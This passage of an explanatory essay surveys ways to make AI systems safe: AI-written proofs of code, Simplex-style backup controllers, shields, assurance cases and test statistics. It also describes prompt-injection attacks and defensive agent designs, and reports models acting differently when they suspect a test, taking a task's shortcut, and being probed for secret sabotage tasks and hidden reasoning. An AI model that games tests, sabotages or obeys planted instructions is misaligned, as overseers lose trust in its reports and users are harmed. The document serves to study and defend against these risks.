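Nine years later, that advice looks out of date, at least for simple properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random input to a library to see whether it crashes.

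The team turned each test into a theorem. A typical one states that for every input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs and a proof assistant called Rocq checked them, so nobody has to read them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

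Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. In some cases, the proof therefore covers a repaired version of the library, and users of the old version don't benefit until they update.

The theorems cover only the parts of a library that the test program uses, and a function that returns the wrong answer without crashing still satisfies them. They also assume a single-threaded program, faultless hardware and a RISC-V processor, a type that few servers or phones use. The restriction to RISC-V may not last, since eight days later the security firm Zellic announced a proof covering a complete program for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. Leip believes this proof is the first of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

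Claude's few weeks and the 20 person-years for seL4 aren't directly comparable, because "never crashes" is a much weaker claim than "does everything the specification requires". But Claude also produced some proofs of the stronger kind. It wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and verified it by proving that the code follows a formal description of Python. To validate the description itself, the team ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

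Google DeepMind went further in November, announcing in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) that its AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. That is more than twice the length of seL4's code. To check that the theorems weren't trivially true, the team put two old bugs back into test versions and proved that each one made a theorem false.

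Here too, deciding what to prove is increasingly the hard part, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out from experience at a verification company in *The proof is in the spec*. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". A buyer could then at least see what was missing from the list.

### Why it works, and what a neural network lacks

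Safety by construction worked in these cases under three conditions. People could state the unwanted behaviour exactly, a compiler or proof checker rejected any program or proof that broke the rules, and the code had an author who could correct it. That author can be an AI, as Claude's repairs show.

Only simple properties of a trained neural network can be stated exactly, such as always giving one of five urgency levels. Nobody has an exact definition of harmful medical advice. Ordinary software has this problem too. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there is no formula, only guidelines and taste. A language model's answers are much more like a user interface than a database.

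Ordinary training also has no step that rejects weights for breaking a rule, as a compiler rejects code. It lowers an average penalty, which only makes bad behaviour rarer. A developer could run a verifier on the finished network, but the largest network in this year's verification competition was tiny compared with a modern language model.

Of these missing pieces, an author who can correct the code may be the hardest to replace. When a proof fails because a library lacks a length check, Claude can add the check and try again. When a verifier finds an input that a network gets wrong, the developer has no faulty line to correct and must retrain the network, then verify all of it again. Training a network to be easier to verify is the nearest equivalent to writing code and proof together, but so far it greatly reduces accuracy.

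Much of an AI product is still ordinary code, including the software that runs the model. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked a Claude model to formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents and got 16 sets of corrections. They add that this method finds bugs very effectively but doesn't yet establish that the code is correct.

Engineers could write the triage assistant's log, its connection to patient records and its oxygen rule in a memory-safe language and prove exact properties of each. The hospital could be confident that the rule runs on every reading and that no note, however long, overwrites a patient's data. The hospital would still have to test whether the model assigns the right triage level to a patient with chest pain and normal oxygen.

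## Building safety into the system around the model

The triage assistant's safety depends on the model, the nurse, the oxygen clip and how they affect one another, so proving that the code around the assistant follows its rules is not enough to show that it is safe to use. Some engineers and computer scientists go further and argue that a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. If they are right, developers should put much of their safety work into the surrounding system. Control engineers and security researchers have developed several ways to do this.

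### Accidents in which every part works

According to Leveson (2011) in *Engineering a Safer World*, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though nothing on it had broken. The landing legs produced a false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as they normally did. The programmers had instructions to treat such a signal as touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the legs would affect the software.

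Leveson, an engineer at MIT, calls this a component interaction accident, and more reliable components would not have prevented it. She defines reliability as the probability that something keeps meeting its requirements under given conditions, and safety as the absence of unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbourhood. The two goals can also conflict, since a stronger pressure tank bursts less often but causes more damage when it does. The triage assistant can have a component interaction accident too, if the finger clip and the oxygen rule both meet their requirements but a patient who is short of oxygen still waits.

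In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson argued that engineers cannot conclude that a system is safe by showing that each component is safe in isolation. Guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Similarly, firing a gun may be safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall.

She also reports that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has studied came from a faulty implementation of correct and complete requirements, so formal verification would not have prevented them. This is a strong reason not to equate a proof with safety, but it applies more to accidents than to attacks. Heartbleed and Android's memory errors were implementation mistakes, which a memory-safe language or a proof can prevent.

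### Narayanan and Kapoor on misuse

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) apply similar reasoning to language models. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model is never given. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

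They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. The defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. A company that hosts a model can also judge a user's intent much better from the account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, than from any single request.

They limit the claim mostly to misuse and allow exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to make it. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it because a model cannot tell whether the person consented. They add that a developer can still have the model refuse all requests for nude images, because users would lose far less than if it refused all requests for emails.

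Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Where a measure belongs may depend on whether it requires judging the purpose of a request. Refusals require that judgement, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works so well against them. Filtering the pretraining data changes the risk in every use without any such judgement, because a model that never learned a dangerous laboratory technique can't recall it for anyone, however innocent the request looks.

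A model's abilities can also raise the risk in every use. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly released models that find software vulnerabilities added little risk. Models have since become very good at finding them, and the attachment in a phishing email is no longer the only dangerous part of an attack that a model might help with.

Even so, a model's surroundings can change how much its properties contribute to safety. A developer who connects a filtered model to a search engine undoes part of the safeguard without changing the model's weights. So a claim about a model's safety needs to specify what the model is connected to, although "Safety is not a model property" is too strong as a general rule.

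### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers often have to use a component that nobody can verify. Crenshaw (2008) credits a well-known solution, the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three main parts:

- a capable main controller, such as a neural network, that nobody has fully verified;
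- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified;
- a switch, also verified, that hands control to the backup before it is too late for the backup to help.

The switch has to act before something goes wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The switch therefore has to keep the car within the smaller set of collision-free states from which the backup can still recover.

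If the backup controller simply brakes as hard as possible, the boundary of this region is easy to calculate:

speed² ≤ 2 × braking deceleration × distance to the wall

Suppose the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The switch calculates ten times a second where the main controller's next command would take the car. When the car is 28 metres from the wall, holding its speed would leave 26 metres, which is enough to stop, so the switch allows the command. A tenth of a second later, the same command would leave only 24 metres, so the switch rejects it and brakes. The car stops a metre from the wall.

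This works however badly the main controller behaves, because the car starts inside the region, the switch allows only commands that keep it there, and braking from anywhere inside the region never takes the car outside it. Engineers therefore need to verify only the brakes, the switch and the calculation. This verification has two advantages over proofs about a neural network's own behaviour. It does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it when they replace that controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out.

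The guarantee still depends on a model of the world. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, the car will hit the wall at about 43 km/h. The designers could assume that roads are always wet, but then the car would brake 40 metres from every obstacle, even on a dry road.

The backup also needs a safe state to put the system into. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might steer it into a circle clear of obstacles. Filters can also check for too little. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), they mostly check for dangers such as collisions and leaving the road, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. An autonomous ambulance that stopped safely at the roadside would pass such a check even though it hadn't taken its patient to hospital.

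### A backup controller in fighter jets

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with a human pilot as the unverified main controller. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery immediately, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

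In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues recount that around the third shout, Auto GCAS took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

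Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives slightly lower figures, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and says the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes accounted for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, so this is a large benefit. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of rescues leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent, but the count is still much better evidence than a simulation. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the system as still being expanded and upgraded.

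Much of the design work went into keeping the system from interfering with the pilot. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare doesn't interrupt the pilot, because an alert pilot would already have acted. During development, one pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off.

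The backup can cause an accident too. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it checks for such failures and stays off if it finds one. It also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling. A correct recovery manoeuvre during refuelling could destroy both aircraft, which is another example of Leveson's point.

Engineers have begun to use neural networks to control aircraft. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which a network taxis an aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies Leveson's method of hazard analysis to a planned test in which a network flies in formation with another aircraft. A filter is meant to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Besides the filter, the planners wanted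 a human safety pilot on board, a flight plan for every scenario and a simulation of each one beforehand.

### Shielding a system that learns

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward, but some errors are too serious to allow even once. A shield checks each action the program proposes and replaces any that would break a formal rule, such as never letting a water tank overflow.

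Simplex hands control to a complete second controller, whereas a shield can correct a single action and let the learner continue. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes the aim as minimal interference, which means intervening only when the system would otherwise be certain to violate the rule eventually. Because the shield treats the learner as a black box, engineers can change the rule without retraining the learner, which they would have to do if the rule were built into its rewards.

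In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), programs with a shield performed at least as well as those without one, and most learned better, perhaps because they wasted less time on disastrous actions. The method needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. The paper calls this requirement unavoidable, since without such a model nobody can know which actions to allow.

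The triage assistant's oxygen rule is a very simple shield. Most of what a language model writes can't be checked against such an exact rule, so neither a shield nor a Simplex switch can supervise it. The model's actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, are much easier to supervise.

### Agents that read untrusted text

A language-model agent is a program that lets a model use tools, such as a calendar, an email account or a web browser. Everything the model reads arrives as text, and it can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions that someone else has planted in a document. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection.

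Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions or add a second model to detect them, but neither method is guaranteed to work. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the model can be fooled and design the agent to limit the harm. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

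Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. An attacker has sent the user a meeting invitation, and its description tells the agent to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. An ordinary agent might read the calendar, find the instruction and obey it. Under a pattern called plan-then-execute, the agent works like this:

1. Before opening the calendar, the model writes a plan with two steps: read today's entries, then email the boss. The plan includes the boss's address but leaves the message blank.
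2. Ordinary software stores the plan and carries out the first step.
3. The model reads the entries, including the planted one, and writes the message.
4. The software sends the message to the address in the plan.

The model may still obey the planted instruction in step 3, but it can only write the message in that step. The plan has no step for reading the inbox, and the recipient is already fixed. The attacker can still alter the message, perhaps to say that the afternoon's meeting has moved or to include a dangerous link. The boss might well click on the link because the message comes from a colleague.

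The plan protects only the choices the model makes before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asked the agent to send the schedule to whoever organised the first meeting, the address would have to come from the calendar, and an attacker could supply it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which differ in how much influence they leave to planted text.

| Pattern | How the agent works | What planted text can still do |
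|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the steps before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a step, such as the message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
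| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the second model's answers |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before it reads untrusted text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action, but not the reply |

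In the dual-model pattern, the planning model never receives the other model's answer. It uses a placeholder, and ordinary software inserts the real text when a tool needs it.

The patterns are less helpful when a permitted output can cause harm. The triage assistant can produce only five urgency levels, so a sentence planted in a referral letter can't make it email anyone. The sentence could still cause it to rate a patient as less urgent, and that rating is the assistant's most consequential action. The oxygen rule would catch some of these cases, and the nurse would have to catch the rest.

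### What a proof adds

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant to check exactly what agents with a fixed plan can guarantee. It compares each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys planted text. The real agent is secure if planted text can make it reveal only information that the imaginary agent would also reveal to someone. Requiring that an attacker learn nothing would be too strict, because some agents are supposed to share information. For example, if a user wants an agent to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, sending the calendar passes the test, but adding a password reset code to the reply fails it.

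The main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule that takes tools away from the agent. The agent is secure, whatever its plan, if the fence permanently removes every tool an attacker could use through planted text, and does so as soon as the agent first reads such text. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction leads to a single tool call and that the attacker cannot see exactly when the agent acts.

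A restriction that takes effect slightly too late may be useless. Suppose an agent reads an email, then the user's account number, and only then loses the ability to send messages. An instruction in the email can make the agent send out the account number before the restriction takes effect.

Asking the user for approval has a similar weakness. If the user approves "the next message", a planted instruction can cause that message to be one that sends private data, and the software then blocks the reply the user wanted to send. The user therefore has to approve the exact message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so even approving the exact message depends on someone reading it carefully.

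Dongol's theorem is about leaks, so it does not cover an agent that deletes the user's files without revealing anything, or a planner that misunderstands the request.

### What the agent gives up

An agent built on these patterns can no longer do arbitrary tasks. It can send a schedule to a named person, but it can't follow an instruction such as "go through my inbox and deal with anything urgent", because it would have to read the messages before choosing its actions, and those messages could come from anyone. Dongol's fence is even more restrictive in some cases. An agent that loses its email tool when it first reads untrusted text can't answer the email it has just read, or send the schedule in the earlier example.

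A security proof does not reveal this loss. An agent forbidden to use any tools is perfectly secure by Dongol's definition, so developers have to test separately whether an agent still does its job.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the added safety is worth the loss of flexibility. They consider general-purpose agents unlikely to offer meaningful guarantees as long as they rely on the current kind of language model, and they work through ten more limited applications, including a customer-service chatbot and a tool for screening CVs. Their case is convincing for jobs like these, in which the developer knows the possible actions in advance. A chatbot that only links to orders or explains how to change a password loses little by being restricted to a fixed list of actions. A personal assistant would lose much more, because people want one largely for tasks that the developer hasn't listed.

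### Whether these structures are built in

Auto GCAS is clearly added on, judging by what someone would have to remake to remove it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began retrofitting it to existing F-16s in September 2014, and the pilot can switch it off. The F-16 flew without it for decades. It has still saved lives, and pilots trusted it more because they could switch it off.

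The same conclusion applies to most Simplex designs and shields, because engineers deliberately keep them separate from the main controller. This separation makes them easy to verify but also easy to remove. A shield used during training may be a partial exception. The program may never have learned that certain actions are dangerous, so anyone who removed the shield might have to retrain it.

The patterns for agents vary more. A fence is close to an output filter, because the agent keeps working, with more freedom, if someone switches the fence off. Plan-then-execute and the dual-model pattern are built into the system, because they determine how the agent works. To remove them, a programmer would have to rewrite the part that decides which tool to use and when, much as the hospital would have to build a connection before the triage assistant could order drugs. That rewrite might take a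 competent programmer only a day.

These structures are not built into the model, so a developer can replace the model and keep the protection, which is an advantage when models change every few months. But anyone who can get the same model can also build an agent without a plan or a fence. The structures don't stop a stranger from using an agent to write an email, though they do protect a user whose agent reads it.

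## Arguing from evidence that a system is safe

The hospital may have several kinds of evidence about its triage assistant. An engineer has proved that the oxygen rule runs on every reading, testers have tried the model on past cases, and a manager has measured how many bad suggestions the nurses catch. Somebody has to work out what conclusions this evidence supports and explain them to people who weren't involved. The usual way to do this is with an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when the claim is about safety.

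### The parts of an assurance case

Engineers in nuclear power, rail and aerospace have written safety cases for decades. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) trace Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to diagram these cases, to the University of York in the 1990s. Its diagrams show goals (the claims), strategies for supporting them and solutions (the evidence), along with the context, assumptions and justifications. A simpler notation has only claims, arguments and evidence. Both produce a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

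Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, add a fourth element, the defeater, which is a reason to doubt some part of the case. The hospital's top claim is still that version 3 of the assistant rates fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the department's truly urgent patients as non-urgent. A small case for it could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
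|---|---|---|
| Version 3 missed none of 3,000 urgent test cases | The test log | The log leaves out 40 cases in which the assistant crashed |
| The test labels correctly show who was urgent | Two doctors judged every case and agreed | Both doctors could see the original nurse's rating |
| The test patients resemble the patients the department will see | Ages and complaints match last year's records | A stroke unit nearby has closed, and its patients now come here |
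| The assistant in use is the version that was tested | The software displays its version number | The vendor can change the language model without changing the number |

The four sub-claims don't imply the top claim by themselves, so the hospital also needs a side-claim to explain why they are enough. Here it is the statistical claim that 3,000 clean cases would be unlikely if the miss rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher. Side-claims are often much less certain than this, and authors tend to leave them out, so writing them down lets a reviewer challenge them.

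Defeaters can weaken a case in three ways. The closed stroke unit is evidence that a claim is false. The missing crashes cast doubt on the evidence. The visible ratings leave the evidence intact but weaken the inference from it to the claim, because two doctors who followed the nurse would agree even if the nurse was wrong.

### Starting the case with the design

Suppose the developer begins the case before buying any equipment, and writes down the claim that the assistant will rate every patient who is truly short of oxygen as urgent. When the team considers what evidence will support this claim, it finds that nobody has checked the finger clips on dark skin. The team can still choose a different clip, raise the threshold in the rule, or have nurses take a blood sample when a reading is borderline. The sub-claim about versions also affects the contract, because the hospital can refuse to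 sign unless the vendor promises to announce every change to the model.

If the team writes the same case a week before launch, the clips are already in the cupboards and the contract is signed. The easiest way to complete the case is to write that experienced nurses will notice a patient who is short of oxygen. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, calls this an "apologetic safety case", in which the author explains why a flaw is acceptable so that nobody has to redesign the product. It is one of seven traps that the British judge Charles Haddon-Cave passes on in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He also agrees with Kelly and his colleague John McDermid that it is counterproductive to try to reconstruct afterwards the case that should have guided the design.

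Burr and Leslie make a similar complaint about AI ethics. They think methods such as audits come "a moment too late" and are separate from the work of building the system. This is a little too harsh, since a company that expects an audit may design its system differently. But an auditor who finds a problem in a finished language model can usually recommend only adding a filter, training the model further or restricting its market.

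A safety case written early doesn't make the assistant safer unless the team acts on it. The team also can't anticipate everything, because developers learn much of what a language model can do only after training it. But the team can decide which claims it will have to support, and what evidence would be good enough, before it knows which evidence will make the assistant look safe.

### What clean tests can support

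Testing provides most of the evidence about a model's behaviour, and the calculation behind the hospital's 3,000 urgent cases gives a simple formula for how much any clean result can support. If a system fails at random with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when *pn* is about 3, which gives:

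upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as 3 / 10,000, or 0.03 percent. If people use the system a million times a day, it could fail up to 300 times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

The bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the results, and the true rate may be far lower. But to claim a lower rate, a developer needs evidence other than the tests, such as a proof about part of the system or a good record with a very similar system.

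A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, or 470 failures a day in the example. If the developer fixes the fault and then gets a clean result on the same 10,000 tests, the formula no longer applies, because the developer has adjusted the system to pass those tests. The developer needs to run 10,000 new ones.

The tests also have to be independent. Test writers often take a few situations and have a language model reword them many times. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations with 100 wordings each, and the system handles all wordings of a situation alike, the testers have in effect run only 100 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 percent, or 30,000 failures a day.

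### When use stops resembling the tests

The formula also assumes that the tests are representative of real use, which is the hardest condition to maintain. The mix of patients changes with the season. Nurses may learn that certain phrases in a note produce a higher rating, and start using them. Attackers look for inputs that make a system fail, so an input that appears once in a million random samples may arrive a thousand times in an afternoon.

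The system can change too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI products depend on a language model owned by another company, which may update it without telling anyone. Fresh evidence from live use may accumulate too slowly to keep up with these updates. If the department sees 30 truly urgent patients a day and the vendor updates the model every two months, the hospital collects only about 1,800 cases per version. Even with no misses, those cases would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 600 on the miss rate, so the hospital could never establish its claim of 1 in 1,000 from live cases alone.

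Tests can also be less reliable when a language model recognises them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results don't show how it behaves at other times.

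There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). This was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and the post describes the results as very tentative.

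Developers have measured how often models recognise tests more thoroughly than they have measured how this recognition changes the models' behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

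Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests without a failure, but in 96 percent of them the model considers that it might be in a test. If only the other 400 tests show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 0.03 to 0.75 percent, or from 300 to 7,500 failures a day. The higher bound could be too high, since the model may also suspect a test, and behave well, when real users talk to it. It could also be too low, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

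The best remedy is to make the tests indistinguishable from use. The hospital can do this by running the assistant silently on live patients for a few months while nurses decide without seeing its suggestions. This is much harder for rare and dangerous situations, because a developer can't wait for a real opportunity for its model to sabotage a power station, and a simulated one may well look artificial to the model.

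### Putting a probability on a whole case

Someone deciding whether to release a system will want to know how likely its safety case is to be right. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate this for a frontier model using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. The method has three stages: building a logically sound argument from the evidence to the top claim, looking for defeaters and trying to resolve them, and listing the remaining doubts to decide whether they are small enough to accept. It assigns a probability only to a case that has passed the check for soundness.

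Barrett and colleagues worked on part of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment claims that if criminals use the model for a new kind of attack, the developer will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three sub-claims:

- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day;
- the developer revises its safety case within five days of detection;
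- it takes the model offline within one day of learning that the safety claim has become false.

Each sub-claim has evidence and a side-claim about whether that evidence is adequate. A further side-claim says that the three activities follow each other without delay. That makes seven components, and the top claim needs all of them. If they are independent, the confidence in the top claim is the product of the seven probabilities. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead:

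confidence ≥ 1 − (doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubt₇)

With example values such as 0.6 for the evidence on monitoring and 0.9 for the evidence on revising the case, multiplication gave a confidence of about 0.2, and adding up the doubts gave zero. The values were only illustrations, so these results don't describe any real model. The reverse calculation is more informative. To be 95 percent confident in the top claim, the developer would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in each of the seven components, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. It is hard to imagine anyone being that sure that executives would switch off their most profitable product within a day. A complete safety case has many more than seven components, so the confidence required in each would be even higher.

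The hospital would have the same problem. If it is 98 percent sure of each of its four sub-claims and of the side-claim, it can be only about 90 percent sure of the top claim. Suppose an engineer then adds a sixth component, that the records system passes the nurse's note to the assistant unaltered, and is 98 percent sure of that too. The figure drops to 89 percent, though the assistant hasn't changed and the case has improved. The old figure was too high because leaving the assumption out amounted to treating it as certain. The figure therefore depends partly on how many doubts the engineers wrote down, so a sloppy case can easily score higher than a thorough one.

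Bloomfield and Rushby accept that absolute numbers for confidence in a safety argument mean little, and recommend them mainly for comparing versions of an argument or finding its weakest part. Practitioners are more sceptical. Of 19 interviewed for an earlier study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view.

To estimate the individual probabilities, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to act as a panel of experts such as economists and policy analysts, compare answers and revise them. The panel estimated a 67 percent chance that developers' incentives would discourage a shutdown and a 19 percent chance that a scheming model would get round fine-tuning. The answers varied by only a few percentage points across ten repeats, which the researchers count as an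 advantage. However, 50 copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

The method seems more useful for directing work than for deciding whether to release a system. The hospital, for example, would learn from it that a second batch of 3,000 cases is less useful than an hour spent finding out whether the vendor changes the model unannounced. Where a number matters, Barrett and colleagues suggest stating it in the claim and arguing for it there, as the hospital does with its 1 in 1,000.

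### Cases for systems that nobody fully specified

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, think that traditional safety cases rely on assumptions that AI systems don't meet. Designers of an aircraft control system start from a specification, analyse how each part can fail, and can expect it to stay the same until the next certified change. Developers of a language model have to discover its abilities, and they discover some of them only after release.

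They therefore propose a case that grows with the system. A risk assessment at the design stage determines what the case must claim and what evidence it will need. Tests and monitoring later supply that evidence, and the case is updated with each new version of the system. They envisage one software tool to help developers build cases, another for a government body or accredited assessor to check them, and a registry to store the approved versions.

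They also classify what goes into a case, so that case writers can reuse argument templates. Claims may assert a property, set a limit the system must respect, or describe what the system can or cannot do. Evidence may come from sources such as tests, formal proofs, experts, field data or studies of a model's internal workings. They intend the categories to overlap. The main benefit of the categories is probably that case writers have to state what kind of argument they are making, because each kind has its own weak point.

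Often there is no reliable record of the right answer, so a developer argues by comparison that its system is no worse than whatever people use now. If nurses working alone rate 1 in 200 urgent patients as non-urgent, the hospital could claim that the assistant does no worse, and would need only about 600 urgent cases with no misses to support this. But Lee and colleagues note that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines were never formally certified. A hospital that has never measured its nurses' miss rate doesn't know what rate the assistant has to match.

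Lee and colleagues illustrate the approach with an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Such an example can show that the template is usable, but testing whether it helps people catch dangerous flaws would require giving the same flawed system to teams with and without the template.

### What developers have published

Anthropic has published several documents that come close to safety cases for its models. The first, the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* of Anthropic (2025), concerns Claude Opus 4 and the possibility that the model's own actions might contribute to a later catastrophe. Its top claim is that this risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". The argument rests mainly on three sub-claims:

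1. The model is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

For the second claim, Anthropic gave the model a harmless main task and a harmful secret task to complete without being caught. When the model reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic admits that better prompting might have produced more skilful deception, and after each claim it asks whether the model could have faked the result. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the model pretended to be incompetent, partly because the company had trained it hard to perform well.

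The report then considers nine specific routes to catastrophe, such as hidden flaws in code or poisoned training data for a later model. Anthropic was least able to rule out the model deliberately leaking company secrets, which is also the route furthest from a catastrophe. The report gives no overall probability because Anthropic's staff could not agree on one.

Anthropic deliberately calls the document a risk report rather than a safety case. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains that in other industries "safety case" implies rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. The 3/n formula also doesn't suit catastrophes, since nobody can run enough realistic trials and even one failure would be unacceptable. The 2025 argument therefore depends heavily on what the model could not do, and that kind of argument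 stops holding as models improve. Anthropic expected this and warned that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards.

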